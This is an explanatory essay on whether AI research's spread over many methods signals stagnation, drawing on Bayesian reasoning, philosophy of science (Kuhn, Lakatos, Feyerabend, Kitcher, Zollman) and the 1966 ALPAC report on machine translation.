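# Does the spread of AI research over many methods show a lack of progress?

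## The claim and how it can be tested

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), a branch of computer science, try to make machines do things that take intelligence in people, such as holding a conversation, proving a theorem or driving a car. John McCarthy named the field in the proposal for a 1956 workshop, which did not define intelligence. As a result, Nguyen writes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, a philosophical study from Google DeepMind, early researchers each picked a capability, such as reasoning or language, brought their own theory to it and judged progress by their own standards. Seventy years later, AI researchers still pursue many methods that seem largely unrelated. Some observers conclude that nobody is getting closer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability of one system to do most intellectual tasks that people can do.

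### The approaches that recur

For several decades the leading approach was symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate explicit symbols using coded rules of logic. SHRDLU, a program from the late 1960s, could answer whether a pyramid can support a block, but only inside a small tabletop world built by hand. Such handmade worlds did not scale up to realistic settings, according to Quanta Magazine. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a July 2026 survey of rival methods on the AI news site Transformer, describes a medical example. In the 1970s, researchers asked doctors how they recognise bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules, so the program lacked any knowledge the doctors could not put into words.

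A neural network is a system of simple connected units that learns the strengths of its connections from data. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed an early one, the perceptron, in the late 1950s. Deep learning uses many layers of such units.

Probabilistic methods, often called Bayesian, represent uncertainty as numbers and revise the numbers as data come in. Evolutionary methods generate many candidate solutions, keep the ones that score best and vary those again. Researchers in embodied robotics hold that intelligence depends on having a body and acting in the world. One of them, Rodney Brooks, had given up on internal models altogether by the late 1980s because "the world is its own best model". Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, making actions that earn reward more likely. Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, are very large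 neural networks that developers first train to predict the next piece of text. Most of them use the transformer, a network design from 2017.

Some of these approaches led the field at different times. The Computing Research Association's *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025) lists symbolic processing, knowledge-based systems and statistical machine learning as earlier paradigms, and treats deep networks and language models as only the latest. So a list of everything the field has ever tried will overstate how many methods are serious contenders at any one time.

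### The argument

The sceptical argument has three steps.

1. AI researchers spread their effort over many methods that have little to do with one another.
2. If the field were nearing general intelligence, researchers would be closing in on one method.
3. So the field is not nearing general intelligence.

If 1 and 2 are true, 3 follows. But 2 is a very strong claim. A single scattered field that later succeeded would cast doubt on it, and few people would defend it without adding "probably", which makes the argument a matter of degree. Step 1 is also open to dispute. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) complain in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that LLMs and their close relatives dominate the most advanced work and have narrowed the search. Sceptics often add that most of the methods lead nowhere. That may well be true, but it is a separate point,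 since one method that works could be enough.

The complaint is older than LLMs (the AI researchers Aaron Sloman and Ronald Brachman both made versions of it), and it has present-day relatives. Bouchard (2025), in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, lists six problems that researchers would have to solve first:

- hierarchical planning, which means breaking a task such as making a sandwich into tasks within tasks;
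- continual learning, so that a system goes on learning after its makers release it;
- learning from video, where a single pixel carries no meaning in the way a word does;
- data efficiency (DeepMind's AlphaStar needed 971,000 human games of StarCraft II, then 60,000 years' worth of practice against itself, to reach grandmaster level);
- generalisation to cases unlike those in the training data;
- reliability, since for many jobs a 90% success rate is useless.

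According to Bouchard, LLMs have made no progress on any of the six problems, and AGI is very unlikely within five to ten years. The problems have different candidate solutions, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning for planning, and no single method appears to solve them all. Together with step 2, these claims complete the sceptical argument.

Bouchard does not add it. The post's argument depends mainly on the problems being unsolved, and much less on there being six of them. If six groups were each solving their own problem, the field would be just as scattered, but it would be advancing. The claim of "no progress" has also become harder to defend. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the model completed unfamiliar test environments in fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Still, Bouchard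 distrusts question-and-answer benchmarks and would rather judge AI by the state of the research itself, which is reasonable but requires knowing how to interpret a scattered field.

### Topics, methods and goals

A field is fragmented when its researchers divide their effort among many methods, topics or goals, and those working on one make little use of results from the others. It can be fragmented in one of these ways without being fragmented in the others.

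A conference could cover many topics even if all the research presented there used one method. For example, AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and Waymo's models drive cars. The two teams have little use for each other's results, but both rely on neural networks.

A split over methods looks different, because the researchers want roughly the same thing and disagree about how to get it. Transformer's survey describes some researchers who bet on scaling, which means using the same basic method with more data, computing power and parameters, and others who think scaling will fall short. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, works on world models, which learn how the world behaves and predict the results of actions. His preferred design compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and predicts the next summary, whereas an LLM predicts the next word. Other researchers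 favour pure reinforcement learning, which uses no data that people have selected. GESDA's *Alternative AI* describes neurosymbolic AI as combining statistical learning with structured prior knowledge.

Some researchers have moved from LLMs to world models. *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI* (O'Brien, 2026) describes Louis Castricato, who was in his eighth year of studying LLMs when he decided that only applications were left to work on. He left his doctorate and founded a world-model company. People define "world model" differently depending on whether they want to build a robot or a video game, and Fei-Fei Li, one of the most prominent researchers in the area, calls it one of the field's most overloaded terms.

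The rival methods share many parts, and a count of camps doesn't measure that overlap. LeCun's plan combines a world model with reinforcement learning. Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, want the field to rely on self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from the structure of unlabelled data. They credit the same technique with the rise of LLMs.

Researchers also disagree about the goal. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which they measure by how fast a system picks up new tasks, including useful ones that no human can do. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue against having any single goal. They argue that the shared word "AGI" creates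 an illusion of consensus. They would see more spread as an improvement, because they want the field to pursue many specific goals by many routes, with computing resources divided more evenly among them.

Step 2 of the sceptical argument is about methods. Evidence that AI papers cover many topics, or that researchers have different goals, does not directly support or undermine it, though it is easy to mistake a count of topics for evidence about methods.

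### What would count as progress

"Progress" can also mean several things. It can mean better systems, which do more tasks or do them more reliably or at lower cost. It can mean better understanding, so that researchers can explain what a system does and predict when it will fail. Or it can mean getting closer to general intelligence.

Progress in AI systems and progress in understanding them have often happened separately. By Nguyen's account, researchers could trace every step of a symbolic program, but the programs failed outside carefully limited settings. Deep learning systems work in more settings, but researchers understand them less. They can predict a network's final training error from its size, data and computing power, but they have no general theory of when it will work on unfamiliar inputs. Nguyen argues that this happens because AI developers use the same scores to measure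 systems and to improve them. A team can adopt whatever raises the score without anyone knowing why it works, and teams with no common theory can still build on each other's results.

Nguyen comes close to agreeing with the sceptics on one point. He warns that without a reasonably clear idea of intelligence, evaluation may split among separate tasks and research programmes, which harms cumulative progress. But this warning is about understanding, and the same paper describes AI's technological advance as rapid. The warning does not support the view that systems have stopped improving.

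Better systems also need not be more general. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Building better calculators would be progress of a kind, but it would not advance general intelligence.

How near AGI is depends on how it is defined, and researchers do not agree on a definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites a survey from two decades ago that gathered more than seventy definitions of intelligence, and the AGI Society states that no test for AGI is generally accepted. Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argue that the best LLMs already qualify as AGI. As Johnson of UC San Diego summarises their case, these models converse adequately and solve expert problems in several fields. Marcus, Quattrociocchi and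 Capraro reply in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success on benchmarks does not amount to general intelligence.

### When a sign is evidence

If AI research is spread over many methods, that is evidence of a lack of progress only if such a spread is more likely in a stagnant field than in an advancing one. Showing that stagnant fields are usually spread over many methods is not enough, because advancing fields may be spread out just as often.

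Some invented figures show the size of the effect. Imagine 200 fields, 100 of them stagnant and 100 advancing, so that the odds are even at the start. Say that 90% of the stagnant fields are scattered and so are 80% of the advancing ones. That makes 90 + 80 = 170 scattered fields, of which 90 are stagnant. In symbols:

P(stagnant | scattered) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 0.53

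Seeing the scatter raises the probability of stagnation from 50% to about 53%. Trying other made-up values shows that the result depends on the gap between the two rates.

| Scattered, if stagnant | Scattered, if advancing | Probability of stagnation after seeing scatter |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 75% |
| 90% | 80% | 53% |
| 80% | 80% | 50% |
| 80% | 90% | 47% |

With the original figures, it would take ten independent signs of the same strength to raise the probability above 75%, and ten people pointing out the same spread of methods do not count as ten independent signs.

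Only 30 of the same 200 fields are concentrated on one method, and 10 of those are stagnant, so learning that a field is concentrated would lower the probability that it is stagnant to 33%. Anyone who takes scatter as a bad sign therefore has to take concentration as a good one. Goldfeder and colleagues take concentration as a bad sign, writing that "homogeneity kills research". Both views could be partly right if the healthiest fields lie somewhere in the middle, but then calling AI "scattered" is weak evidence about its progress until someone measures how scattered it is.

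It is unclear whether the gap between the rates is large, because an advancing field could also show plenty of scatter. Nguyen points out that AI researchers make the things they study, so success itself adds topics, as each new generation of systems brings new abilities and failures to investigate. Methods may multiply too. Transformer's survey finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working, yet it describes prominent researchers leaving to try something else. But scatter would also appear in a field where nothing works well, since nobody there would have a reason to abandon a favourite method. No field has ever reached general intelligence, so the rate for "fields that are nearing it" has to be estimated by analogy with other sciences and from AI's own smaller successes.

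The same test applies to an argument similar to the sceptical one. In Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese essay on why people still decline to call GPT-6 AGI, Hu Zhe reasons that the dispute would have ended if a model had crossed the line. But *Definitional alignment* recounts that when a research team claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4, the two sides largely agreed on what the model did and disagreed about whether it counted. People who disagree about the definition can go on disagreeing whatever the machine does, so their dispute is poor evidence of whether a model has crossed the line.

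A better estimate has to draw on several sources. Theories of science offer reasons why a healthy field might or might not have competing approaches, and the history of AI's funding collapses shows whether fragmentation came before them and helped to cause them. The field was also divided from 1990 to 2011, and we know what followed. Counts of papers can test step 1 if they separate methods from topics. Researchers can compare rival methods under equal conditions to find out how many of the supposed advances are real, and the design of current systems shows whether lines of work that looked unrelated were later combined. Surveys of researchers and investment in new laboratories show what informed people expect, but this is weaker evidence because those people may be reacting to the same spread of methods. The most direct evidence is the measured ability of AI systems. If they are improving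 on a wide range of unfamiliar tasks, that is good evidence of progress, however many methods researchers are arguing about.

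## What theories of science say about competing approaches

Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, wrote the best-known account of how sciences divide and unite, *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), and parts of it favour the sceptics. Kuhn writes that until the end of the seventeenth century, people who studied light had no generally accepted view of what it was. Some thought that objects gave off particles, some that light was a change in the medium between the object and the eye, and some that the eye itself sent something out. Each school concentrated on the observations it could explain best and gave makeshift explanations for the rest or postponed them. Writers on optics could take nothing for granted, so each started from the foundations and spent many pages arguing with the other schools. Kuhn grants that they were scientists but says their work added up to "something less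 than science".

This stage ends when a field acquires a paradigm. Kuhn uses the word for an example of successful work whose theory, methods and instruments later researchers copy and extend. Newton's *Opticks* was the first paradigm for the study of light. Researchers who share a paradigm stop debating fundamentals and work on narrow puzzles in much more detail. Kuhn calls this work normal science.

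The study of electricity followed the same pattern, but faster. In the early eighteenth century there were almost as many views of electricity as important experimenters. One group thought it was a fluid. Their theory explained attraction and repulsion poorly, but it gave several of them the idea of bottling the fluid, which led to the invention in the 1740s of the Leyden jar, which stores electric charge. Benjamin Franklin explained how the jar worked, and most of the next generation accepted his theory, although it never quite explained why two negatively charged objects repel each other. By about 1780 researchers could take the foundations of their subject for granted.

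Researchers in 1740 were not converging on a theory of electricity, but this was a poor guide to the next forty years. The losing schools in a field can also produce useful work. Newton built his paradigm from concepts and techniques that the rival schools of optics had developed.

### Young fields and fields about to change

A field that already has a paradigm can also split up. In the early 1770s most chemists believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly released, but there were almost as many versions of the theory as there were chemists studying gases. Lavoisier's oxygen theory soon replaced them all. In the 1890s physicists were trying to fit the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light waves, into Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. Their theories also multiplied before Einstein published special relativity in 1905. Kuhn calls this multiplying of versions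 "a very usual symptom of crisis". Except for Copernicus's, the revolutions he examines came no more than ten or twenty years after the multiplying began.

A spread of rival theories might mean that a field is centuries away from agreement, or that it is about to make its biggest advance. Kuhn's description of a crisis gives some help in telling these apart. In a crisis, researchers who once agreed on a theory are mostly producing variants of it, and the theory is failing on problems they had considered all but solved. AI today fits this description only in part. The researchers who have left LLMs for world models still use neural networks and self-supervised learning, so they have far more in common with LLM researchers than the schools of optics had with each other. But a crisis also requires the old method to be failing, and there is little hard evidence that scaling is.

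Kuhn's cases don't justify forecasting a revolution, because he started from famous revolutions and looked backwards. His method can show that theories often multiply before a revolution, but to predict one, we would also need to know how often theories multiply without a revolution following.

Margaret Masterman, a pioneer of language processing by computer, argued that Kuhn had confused fields that have no paradigm with fields that have too many. In her essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), a collection of responses to his book, she put the "information sciences" of her day in the second group. In such a field, she argued, each technique supports real puzzle-solving, and its technology can become quite advanced. But each technique also defines the subject more narrowly than people intuitively understand it, and the definitions clash, so the field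 makes progress locally but not in the long run.

Masterman's account of fields with too many paradigms is close to the sceptical argument about AI, but it better accommodates the field's visible local progress. She expected such a period to end when somebody found a deeper and cruder paradigm that made its rivals collapse or absorbed them. However, she conceded that only hindsight can distinguish a field with too many paradigms from the early days of a unified science, whose separate lines of research later turn out to support one another. If she was right, nobody can tell from the current spread of methods alone whether AI lacks progress. She was not much impressed by agreement either, and complained of "fashion-following scientists" who copied a technique before anyone had checked that it suited the problem, especially where computers made the work look rigorous.

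### Judging each line of work by its results

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who co-edited that volume, rejected the idea that a healthy science normally has one paradigm. Lakatos wrote that such monopolies had been rare and short, and that "the sooner competition starts, the better for progress". He proposed to judge each research programme separately. A programme is a series of theories that share a hard core of assumptions, which its followers refuse to give up. When predictions fail, they instead adjust a "protective belt" of other assumptions. For example, when a planet strays from its predicted orbit, Newtonians keep the law of gravity and look for another body pulling on it.

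Whether this is good science depends on what the adjustments lead to. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains, a programme is progressive if its new versions predict facts that neither the older versions nor any rival predicted, and some of those predictions come true. Halley used Newton's theory to predict when and where a comet would return, and it arrived on schedule, about 76 years after its previous appearance. A programme is degenerating if its new versions predict nothing new, or if their new predictions keep failing.

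Niels Bohr's model of the atom, which Lakatos describes, was each of these in turn. In 1913 the model seemed to be in trouble because it could not account for some spectral lines that physicists attributed to hydrogen. Bohr replied that the lines came from helium and correctly predicted that they would appear in a tube containing helium and chlorine but no hydrogen. The physicist Alfred Fowler then pointed out that the model's wavelengths were slightly off. Bohr had treated the nucleus as fixed, and when he allowed for its motion, his predictions matched the measurements. Some years later, his followers were changing m² to m(m + 1) in a formula for molecules only because it fitted the data, and a rival theory, wave mechanics, soon replaced Bohr's.

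This test does not depend on the number of rivals, since a field could have ten progressive programmes or a single degenerating one. Applying it to AI means asking which predictions each method's supporters made that others did not expect and that turned out to be true. Scaling does fairly well, since researchers can predict a network's training error in advance, though this tells them much less about which tasks the system will be able to do. A higher benchmark score counts in a method's favour only if someone's theory gave a reason to expect it. That seems too harsh for a field that also builds things. If a machine does something useful that no machine could do before, that is progress of a kind, even if nobody expected it.

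A more serious difficulty is that it can take decades to tell which approach is better. The kinetic theory, which explains heat as the motion of atoms, lagged behind its rival for decades before it accounted for Brownian motion (the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid) in 1905. Lakatos therefore wanted to shelter young programmes from powerful rivals for a while, provided they would count as progressive if the rival did not exist. Degenerating programmes also sometimes recover. Neural networks were unfashionable in AI for long periods and survived. So people who say that most current methods lead nowhere are making a forecast. They are probably right, but they can't yet say which methods will fail.

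Lakatos sets no deadline for results, so people could work on a method for thirty years without any and still claim to be protecting it. He would presumably say a field lacked progress if researchers in every programme were explaining away their failures and none were predicting anything new, however many programmes there were.

Paul Feyerabend, another contributor to Lakatos and Musgrave's volume, argued that a field needs rival theories even when one is well ahead. He began with the principle of tenacity, his name for the rule that scientists should pick a promising theory and stick to it despite contrary evidence. This can be reasonable because theories improve, and tests usually rely on other sciences that may be less developed. Astronomers tested Copernicus's system with telescopes before anyone had a proper theory of how telescopes and eyes work together. But if scientists can reasonably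 keep a theory that the facts contradict, facts alone will never get rid of a bad one. Feyerabend therefore proposed developing other theories that make its difficulties stand out and might resolve them.

A similar argument applies to methods. LLMs still lack continual learning, for example. As long as every serious system is an LLM, it is hard to tell whether continual learning is difficult for any machine or whether the LLM design is at fault. A rival system that learned continually without much trouble would show that the problem lies in the design.

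Feyerabend also pointed out that nearly everything Kuhn says about normal science is true of organised crime. Safebreakers solve puzzles with established techniques, leave the foundations alone and, when a job fails, blame the safebreaker rather than the tools. They also have a clear aim, money, whereas Kuhn never says what science is for. By Kuhn's description, AI would look mature if all its researchers adopted one method and used it to solve puzzles, even though that method might be incapable of general intelligence.

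### Whether AI is that kind of field

Kuhn set technology, medicine and law apart from the sciences because they exist mainly to meet outside needs. AI is partly technology, which weakens the comparison with optics. Two ways of controlling a robot can both work, even in the same robot, whereas two contradictory theories of light cannot both be true. A split over methods in AI therefore need not end with a winner, so the absence of one is weaker evidence of a lack of progress. AI researchers can also compare the scores of rival systems on the same task. The old schools of optics could make few such comparisons because they disagreed about which phenomena a theory should explain.

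Alan Mackworth, president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, described the field in Kuhn's terms for its fiftieth anniversary in 2006. He wrote that several subfields had well-established paradigms, while others seemed to be in "a state of perpetual revolution". The most common pattern, he said, was an alternation between normal science and revolutionary struggle, at a higher frequency than in other disciplines. Mackworth took this struggle as a sign of health, though presidents tend to be optimistic at anniversaries. One possible explanation for the pattern is that AI's paradigms were never as firm as Newton's, so they were easy to overthrow. Another is that AI researchers learn sooner when a method has failed, because they can build the system and watch it. Frequent revolutions are a bad sign if the first explanation is right and quite a good one if the second is,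 and Mackworth's observation is consistent with both.

It also suggests that AI may be too broad to judge as a whole. One subfield can be doing normal science while another is in crisis, and a survey of the whole field would show only that researchers disagree.

### Why a well-run field backs a method that fails

Feyerabend never said how many rivals a field should keep, although researchers who work on one method are unavailable to work on the others. Philosophers later built mathematical models of this trade-off. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, introduces his model with a story about chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models out of toy parts. Everybody agrees that any one chemist has a better chance with the photographs, so they all use that method, and they still haven't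 found the structure.

Each chemist made a sensible choice, but as a group they did badly. Kitcher accepts that they could all *believe* in the X-ray method while some of them *pursued* the other, but he thinks this answer is incomplete. A chemist who only wants to find the truth herself has no reason to pursue the method less likely to work. She has a reason only if she thinks of herself as part of a group and wants the group to succeed.

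The model assigns each method a return function, which is the chance that the method will produce the answer when n people work on it. In the simplest version, the first few people raise this chance a lot, and each later person raises it by less.

Take ten researchers and two methods, exactly one of which is workable. Method A is the workable one with probability 0.6 and method B with probability 0.4. If n people work on the workable method, they succeed with probability 1 − e^(−n/3), which is 28% for one person, 81% for five and 96% for ten. With n people on A and the rest on B, the field's chance of success is

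P(n) = 0.6 × (1 − e^(−n/3)) + 0.4 × (1 − e^(−(10 − n)/3))

| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance of success through A | Chance of success through B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

If everyone works on the better method, the field succeeds 58% of the time, and if four people move to the worse one it succeeds 81% of the time. The reason is that A is already crowded. The tenth person on A adds less than one percentage point to the field's chances, and the same person working alone on B adds eleven. Kitcher's formula for the best number of people on A is

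n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Here N is the number of researchers, p₁ and p₂ are the two methods' chances of being workable, and k measures how quickly a method responds to extra people. With N = 10 and k = 1/3, the formula gives 5.6, so the best split is six researchers on A and four on B. Even if B is much less promising than A, assigning one researcher to it is worthwhile as long as its chance of being the workable method is above about 5%.

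Some researchers in this field are certain to be working on a method that fails. On average, 4.8 of the ten will be, compared with 4 if everyone works on A. This field is better run even though it wastes more of its researchers' time, so anyone who judged the two fields by counting dead ends would choose the worse one.

The best split depends on the ratio of p₁ to p₂, not on their size, so a divided field isn't necessarily doing well. Suppose that A's chance is only 0.06 and B's 0.04, with a 90% chance that neither method works. Six and four is still the best split, but the field's chance of success is now about 8%. An observer who saw only the split could not tell this field from one with a much better chance of success.

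The number of methods is more informative. Suppose ten researchers face ten equally promising methods, only one of which works. They should each take a different method, and the chance that one of them succeeds is 28%. The sceptics therefore have a fair point that a wide spread can reflect how little anyone knows, even when it is the right policy. With a hundred researchers, ten to a method, the chance of success rises to 96%, although ninety of them are still working on methods that fail.

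Kitcher also considers methods that need a critical mass, where the first few people achieve little, the next few achieve a lot and the last few add little. The best way to divide researchers can then change. If a method needs all ten researchers to reach its full potential, putting everyone on A gives a 60% chance of success, while the six-four split gives only 53%. If five are enough, an even split is certain to succeed. Scaling looks like a method with a high threshold, since training half of a very large model doesn't produce half of the result. People who want AI's resources concentrated could reasonably argue for it using this version of the model, if they were confident that they had picked the right method.

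Two assumptions in Kitcher's model fit AI poorly. He assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer. That is probably true for a molecule, but researchers working on method A might announce that they have achieved general intelligence while those working on method B deny it. He also assumes, to simplify the algebra, that the two methods cannot both succeed. In engineering they often can, and sometimes the best system combines them.

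### Credit for being first

In most fields nobody can assign six people to one method and four to the other. Kitcher therefore asks what "ruthless egoists" would do if they cared only about winning a prize, and if everyone working on the successful method had an equal chance of it. When all ten researchers are on method A, each has a 5.8% chance of the prize. The first to leave for method B would have an 11% chance, so someone leaves, and others follow until there are seven on A and three on B and nobody gains by moving. The field then has a 79% chance of success, which is close to the best a planner could achieve.

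This fails when a method needs a minimum number of people to work. If a method needs all ten people, anyone who leaves A on their own sees their chance of the prize fall from 6% to about 1%, so everyone stays on A. Kitcher's remedy is a certain amount of local autocracy, in which laboratory heads can move a whole group at once.

Under the priority rule, the first scientist to make a discovery gets the credit and everyone else gets little or nothing, however close they were. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens explains the rule as a way of distributing researchers among programmes so that society gets the most benefit. Someone who joins a crowded project is unlikely to finish first, so ambitious researchers have a reason to choose a less crowded one.

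Ten years later, in *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), Strevens studied how the priority rule can go wrong. Muldoon and Weisberg simulated scientists who knew only part of what their colleagues were working on, or had only a limited idea of which projects would succeed. In either case, the scientists' division of labour was no longer the best one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023), a survey of such simulations. In *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (2020), Rubin and Schneider look at how news of a discovery spreads. When two scientists make the same discovery at once, the better-connected one is more likely to get the credit, so people with few connections have less reason to take a risk on a neglected method. Felipe Romero argues in *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) that the defence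 of the rule assumes published findings hold up, while the rule discourages scientists from checking them.

The lack of information is probably the most damaging of these for AI. Experts disagree enormously about whether a given method could lead to general intelligence, and companies keep some of their research secret. Researchers who want credit will still spread out across methods to some degree, but there is no good reason to think the spread we see is close to the best one. It could be too wide or too narrow.

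### Settling too early

Kevin Zollman's 2007 model concerns how scientists share results. It borrows from the problem of a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown odds and must decide how long to try them all before settling on one. In Zollman's version, each scientist always uses whichever of two theories or treatments currently looks better, and revises that opinion after seeing their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. In one arrangement the scientists sit in a ring and hear only from their two neighbours, and in another everyone hears from everyone.

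Zollman found that highly connected groups settled faster but were more likely to settle on the worse option. Suppose that an old drug cures half of all patients and a new one cures 60%. About one time in six, the new drug will cure four or fewer of the first ten people who take it. If every doctor hears about this and goes back to the old drug, nobody collects more data on the new one, and the mistake may never be corrected. In a ring, where each doctor hears only from neighbours, the early results spread slowly, and someone on the far side may still be using the new drug when better results come in. Zollman concluded that a successful community needs "transient diversity", which lasts long enough for each option to be tested fairly and then gives way to agreement.

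Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor reexamined the same model in 2017 and found that the effect appears only when there are few scientists, they gather evidence in small batches, and the two options are nearly equal in quality. Later models, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy survey also covers, include other ways to keep scientists from abandoning an option. If scientists occasionally learn something about the theory they are not using, or are slow to change their minds, a group in which everyone hears everything does better than a poorly connected one. The model therefore gives little reason for AI researchers to stop reading each other's papers.

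Most of AI doesn't seem to meet these conditions, since it has many researchers and some of them can run thousands of trials in a day. The largest training runs may be an exception, because few organisations can afford them and each yields only a handful of results. Any danger of premature agreement in AI is probably greatest there.

In Zollman's model, diversity helps only if it is transient, because a community that stays divided never gets to use what it has learned. Sceptics could apply this to AI's seventy years of rival methods, but those methods have changed over time, while the two options in the model stay the same. A field that kept settling old disputes and opening new ones would also be divided in any year we looked at it.

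### Searching for better approaches

A 2009 model by Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon fits engineering better because it allows several approaches to be worthwhile at once. It represents a research topic as a landscape. Each point is an approach, a particular combination of questions, methods and assumptions, and its height is the value of what that approach would reveal. Two hills rise from a plain, and the simulated scientists can't see them from a distance. "Controls" climb wherever the ground rises and ignore everybody else. "Followers" move to nearby approaches that others have already tried with success. "Mavericks" also learn from what others have tried, but they prefer unvisited ground.

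The mavericks did much better than the followers, and adding a few mavericks to a population of followers improved the whole group's results. This looks like a strong argument for letting researchers work on many different approaches, and Goldfeder and colleagues complain in much the same spirit that homogeneity kills research.

J. McKenzie Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson (2015) traced the original model's conclusions partly to errors, and showed that deliberately seeking novelty need not be the best way to search. They introduced a "swarm" strategy, in which researchers take up approaches close to their neighbours' but slightly different, and showed that it could outperform the novelty-seeking "mavericks". On more rugged landscapes, where a small change of approach can make a large difference to the result, they found reason to doubt that learning from others helps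 much.

Johanna Thoma (also 2015) objected instead that the original model did not really support a division of labour, because its best population consisted entirely of mavericks. She thought this came from implausible rules about how scientists move. Her model has "explorers", who look for approaches very unlike anyone else's, and "extractors", who work near other people without copying them. A mixture of the two did better than either alone, provided the scientists knew enough about each other's work and could move far enough to act on it.

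For AI, whether researchers follow each other's work matters more than which search strategy does best. Researchers spread over many methods will soon take up a promising discovery if they follow what others find, but they may miss it if they know only their own area. Stefano Balietti, Michael Mäs and Dirk Helbing (2015) used a related model to study fragmentation, with simulated scientists searching for the one correct answer to a question. Fragmentation held back progress, and it was worse when scientists listened only to people who already held similar views. Of all these models, this one comes closest to supporting the sceptics.

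### What the models cannot show

Dunja Šešelja, in *Exploring Scientific Inquiry via Agent-Based Modeling*, classes most simulations of this kind as theoretical abstractions and says they are primarily exploratory. They show what could happen in a community that follows certain rules. For example, Kitcher's model refutes, by counterexample, the claim that a well-run field would never support a method that is probably wrong, but it doesn't show whether AI is a well-run field.

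Nobody can calculate the best division of AI research, because nobody knows how likely each method is to work or how quickly it would progress with more people and money. A small change in a model's assumptions can also reverse its result, as happened when ten researchers had to reach a critical mass. The simpler models fix the list of methods at the start, whereas AI researchers keep inventing new methods and combining old ones.

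In the earlier arithmetic, the models are a reason to raise the estimate of how often advancing fields are scattered, which makes scatter a weaker sign of stagnation. They don't show how far to raise it. Measuring how concentrated AI's topics are and comparing the result with a model wouldn't be enough to find out. The benefits of diversity in Thoma's simulations, and the harm in those of Balietti and colleagues, depended on whether people in different camps used each other's results, which a count of topics doesn't measure.

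## Whether past funding collapses followed from fragmentation

If a scattered field is usually a failing one, AI's funding collapses should have come when its researchers were most divided. These collapses are called AI winters, periods when funding for AI and belief in it fall sharply. Four episodes can test this: a 1966 report on machine translation, a 1973 report on British AI, the limits that the US Congress put on military research at about the same time, and the end of a boom in expert systems in the late 1980s. Fragmentation doesn't look like the main cause of any of them, although in Britain a lack of unity was part of the case against the field. Funding is only a rough measure of progress, because sponsors sometimes abandon work that is going well.

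### Machine translation

In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated simple Russian sentences into English. The program had a very small vocabulary, but the demonstration attracted a lot of government money. Ten years later the sponsors were worried about how little the money had produced. The National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation.

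*Language and Machines* (ALPAC, 1966) put government spending over the decade at about $20 million. *ALPAC* (Hutchins, 1996) says the true figure was probably nearer $12–13 million, since the total includes computer equipment, three conferences and the committee's own costs. The money went to a dozen or more groups. They tried several theories of grammar, but most wrote translation rules by hand. *The history of machine translation in a nutshell* (Hutchins, 2014) recounts that American and Soviet researchers also concentrated on one task, translating scientific and technical documents between Russian and English. So the field was spread over many groups, but much less over methods.

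The translations were poor. The committee printed samples from four systems, and one sample called the guinea pigs in a Soviet space experiment "maritime piglets", the literal meaning of the Russian name. The committee also noted that the 1954 program had produced more readable English. Hutchins considers this comparison unfair because IBM and Georgetown had built that program to handle a restricted set of sentences. The economic case was stronger. The Air Force was paying $36 per 1,000 Russian words for machine translations that people then corrected, while human translators on contract charged $33. There was no shortage of translators either, with about 500 looking for work through the employment service in Washington.

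ALPAC wanted research on computational linguistics to continue as science. Its chairman, John Pierce, suggested $2.5–3 million a year for four or five centres, which was more than the government had been spending each year on machine translation. According to Hutchins, however, American research on machine translation virtually ended afterwards for over a decade.

ALPAC probably sped up funding cuts that had already begun. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that sponsors had been growing more pessimistic and cutting funds for four or five years. Georgetown's project received nothing after 1963, and Harvard's ended in 1964. But the decline was not steady. By ALPAC's own figures, Air Force spending fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to about $0.6 million in 1962, then rose to $2 million in 1964. Two university projects continued into the 1970s.

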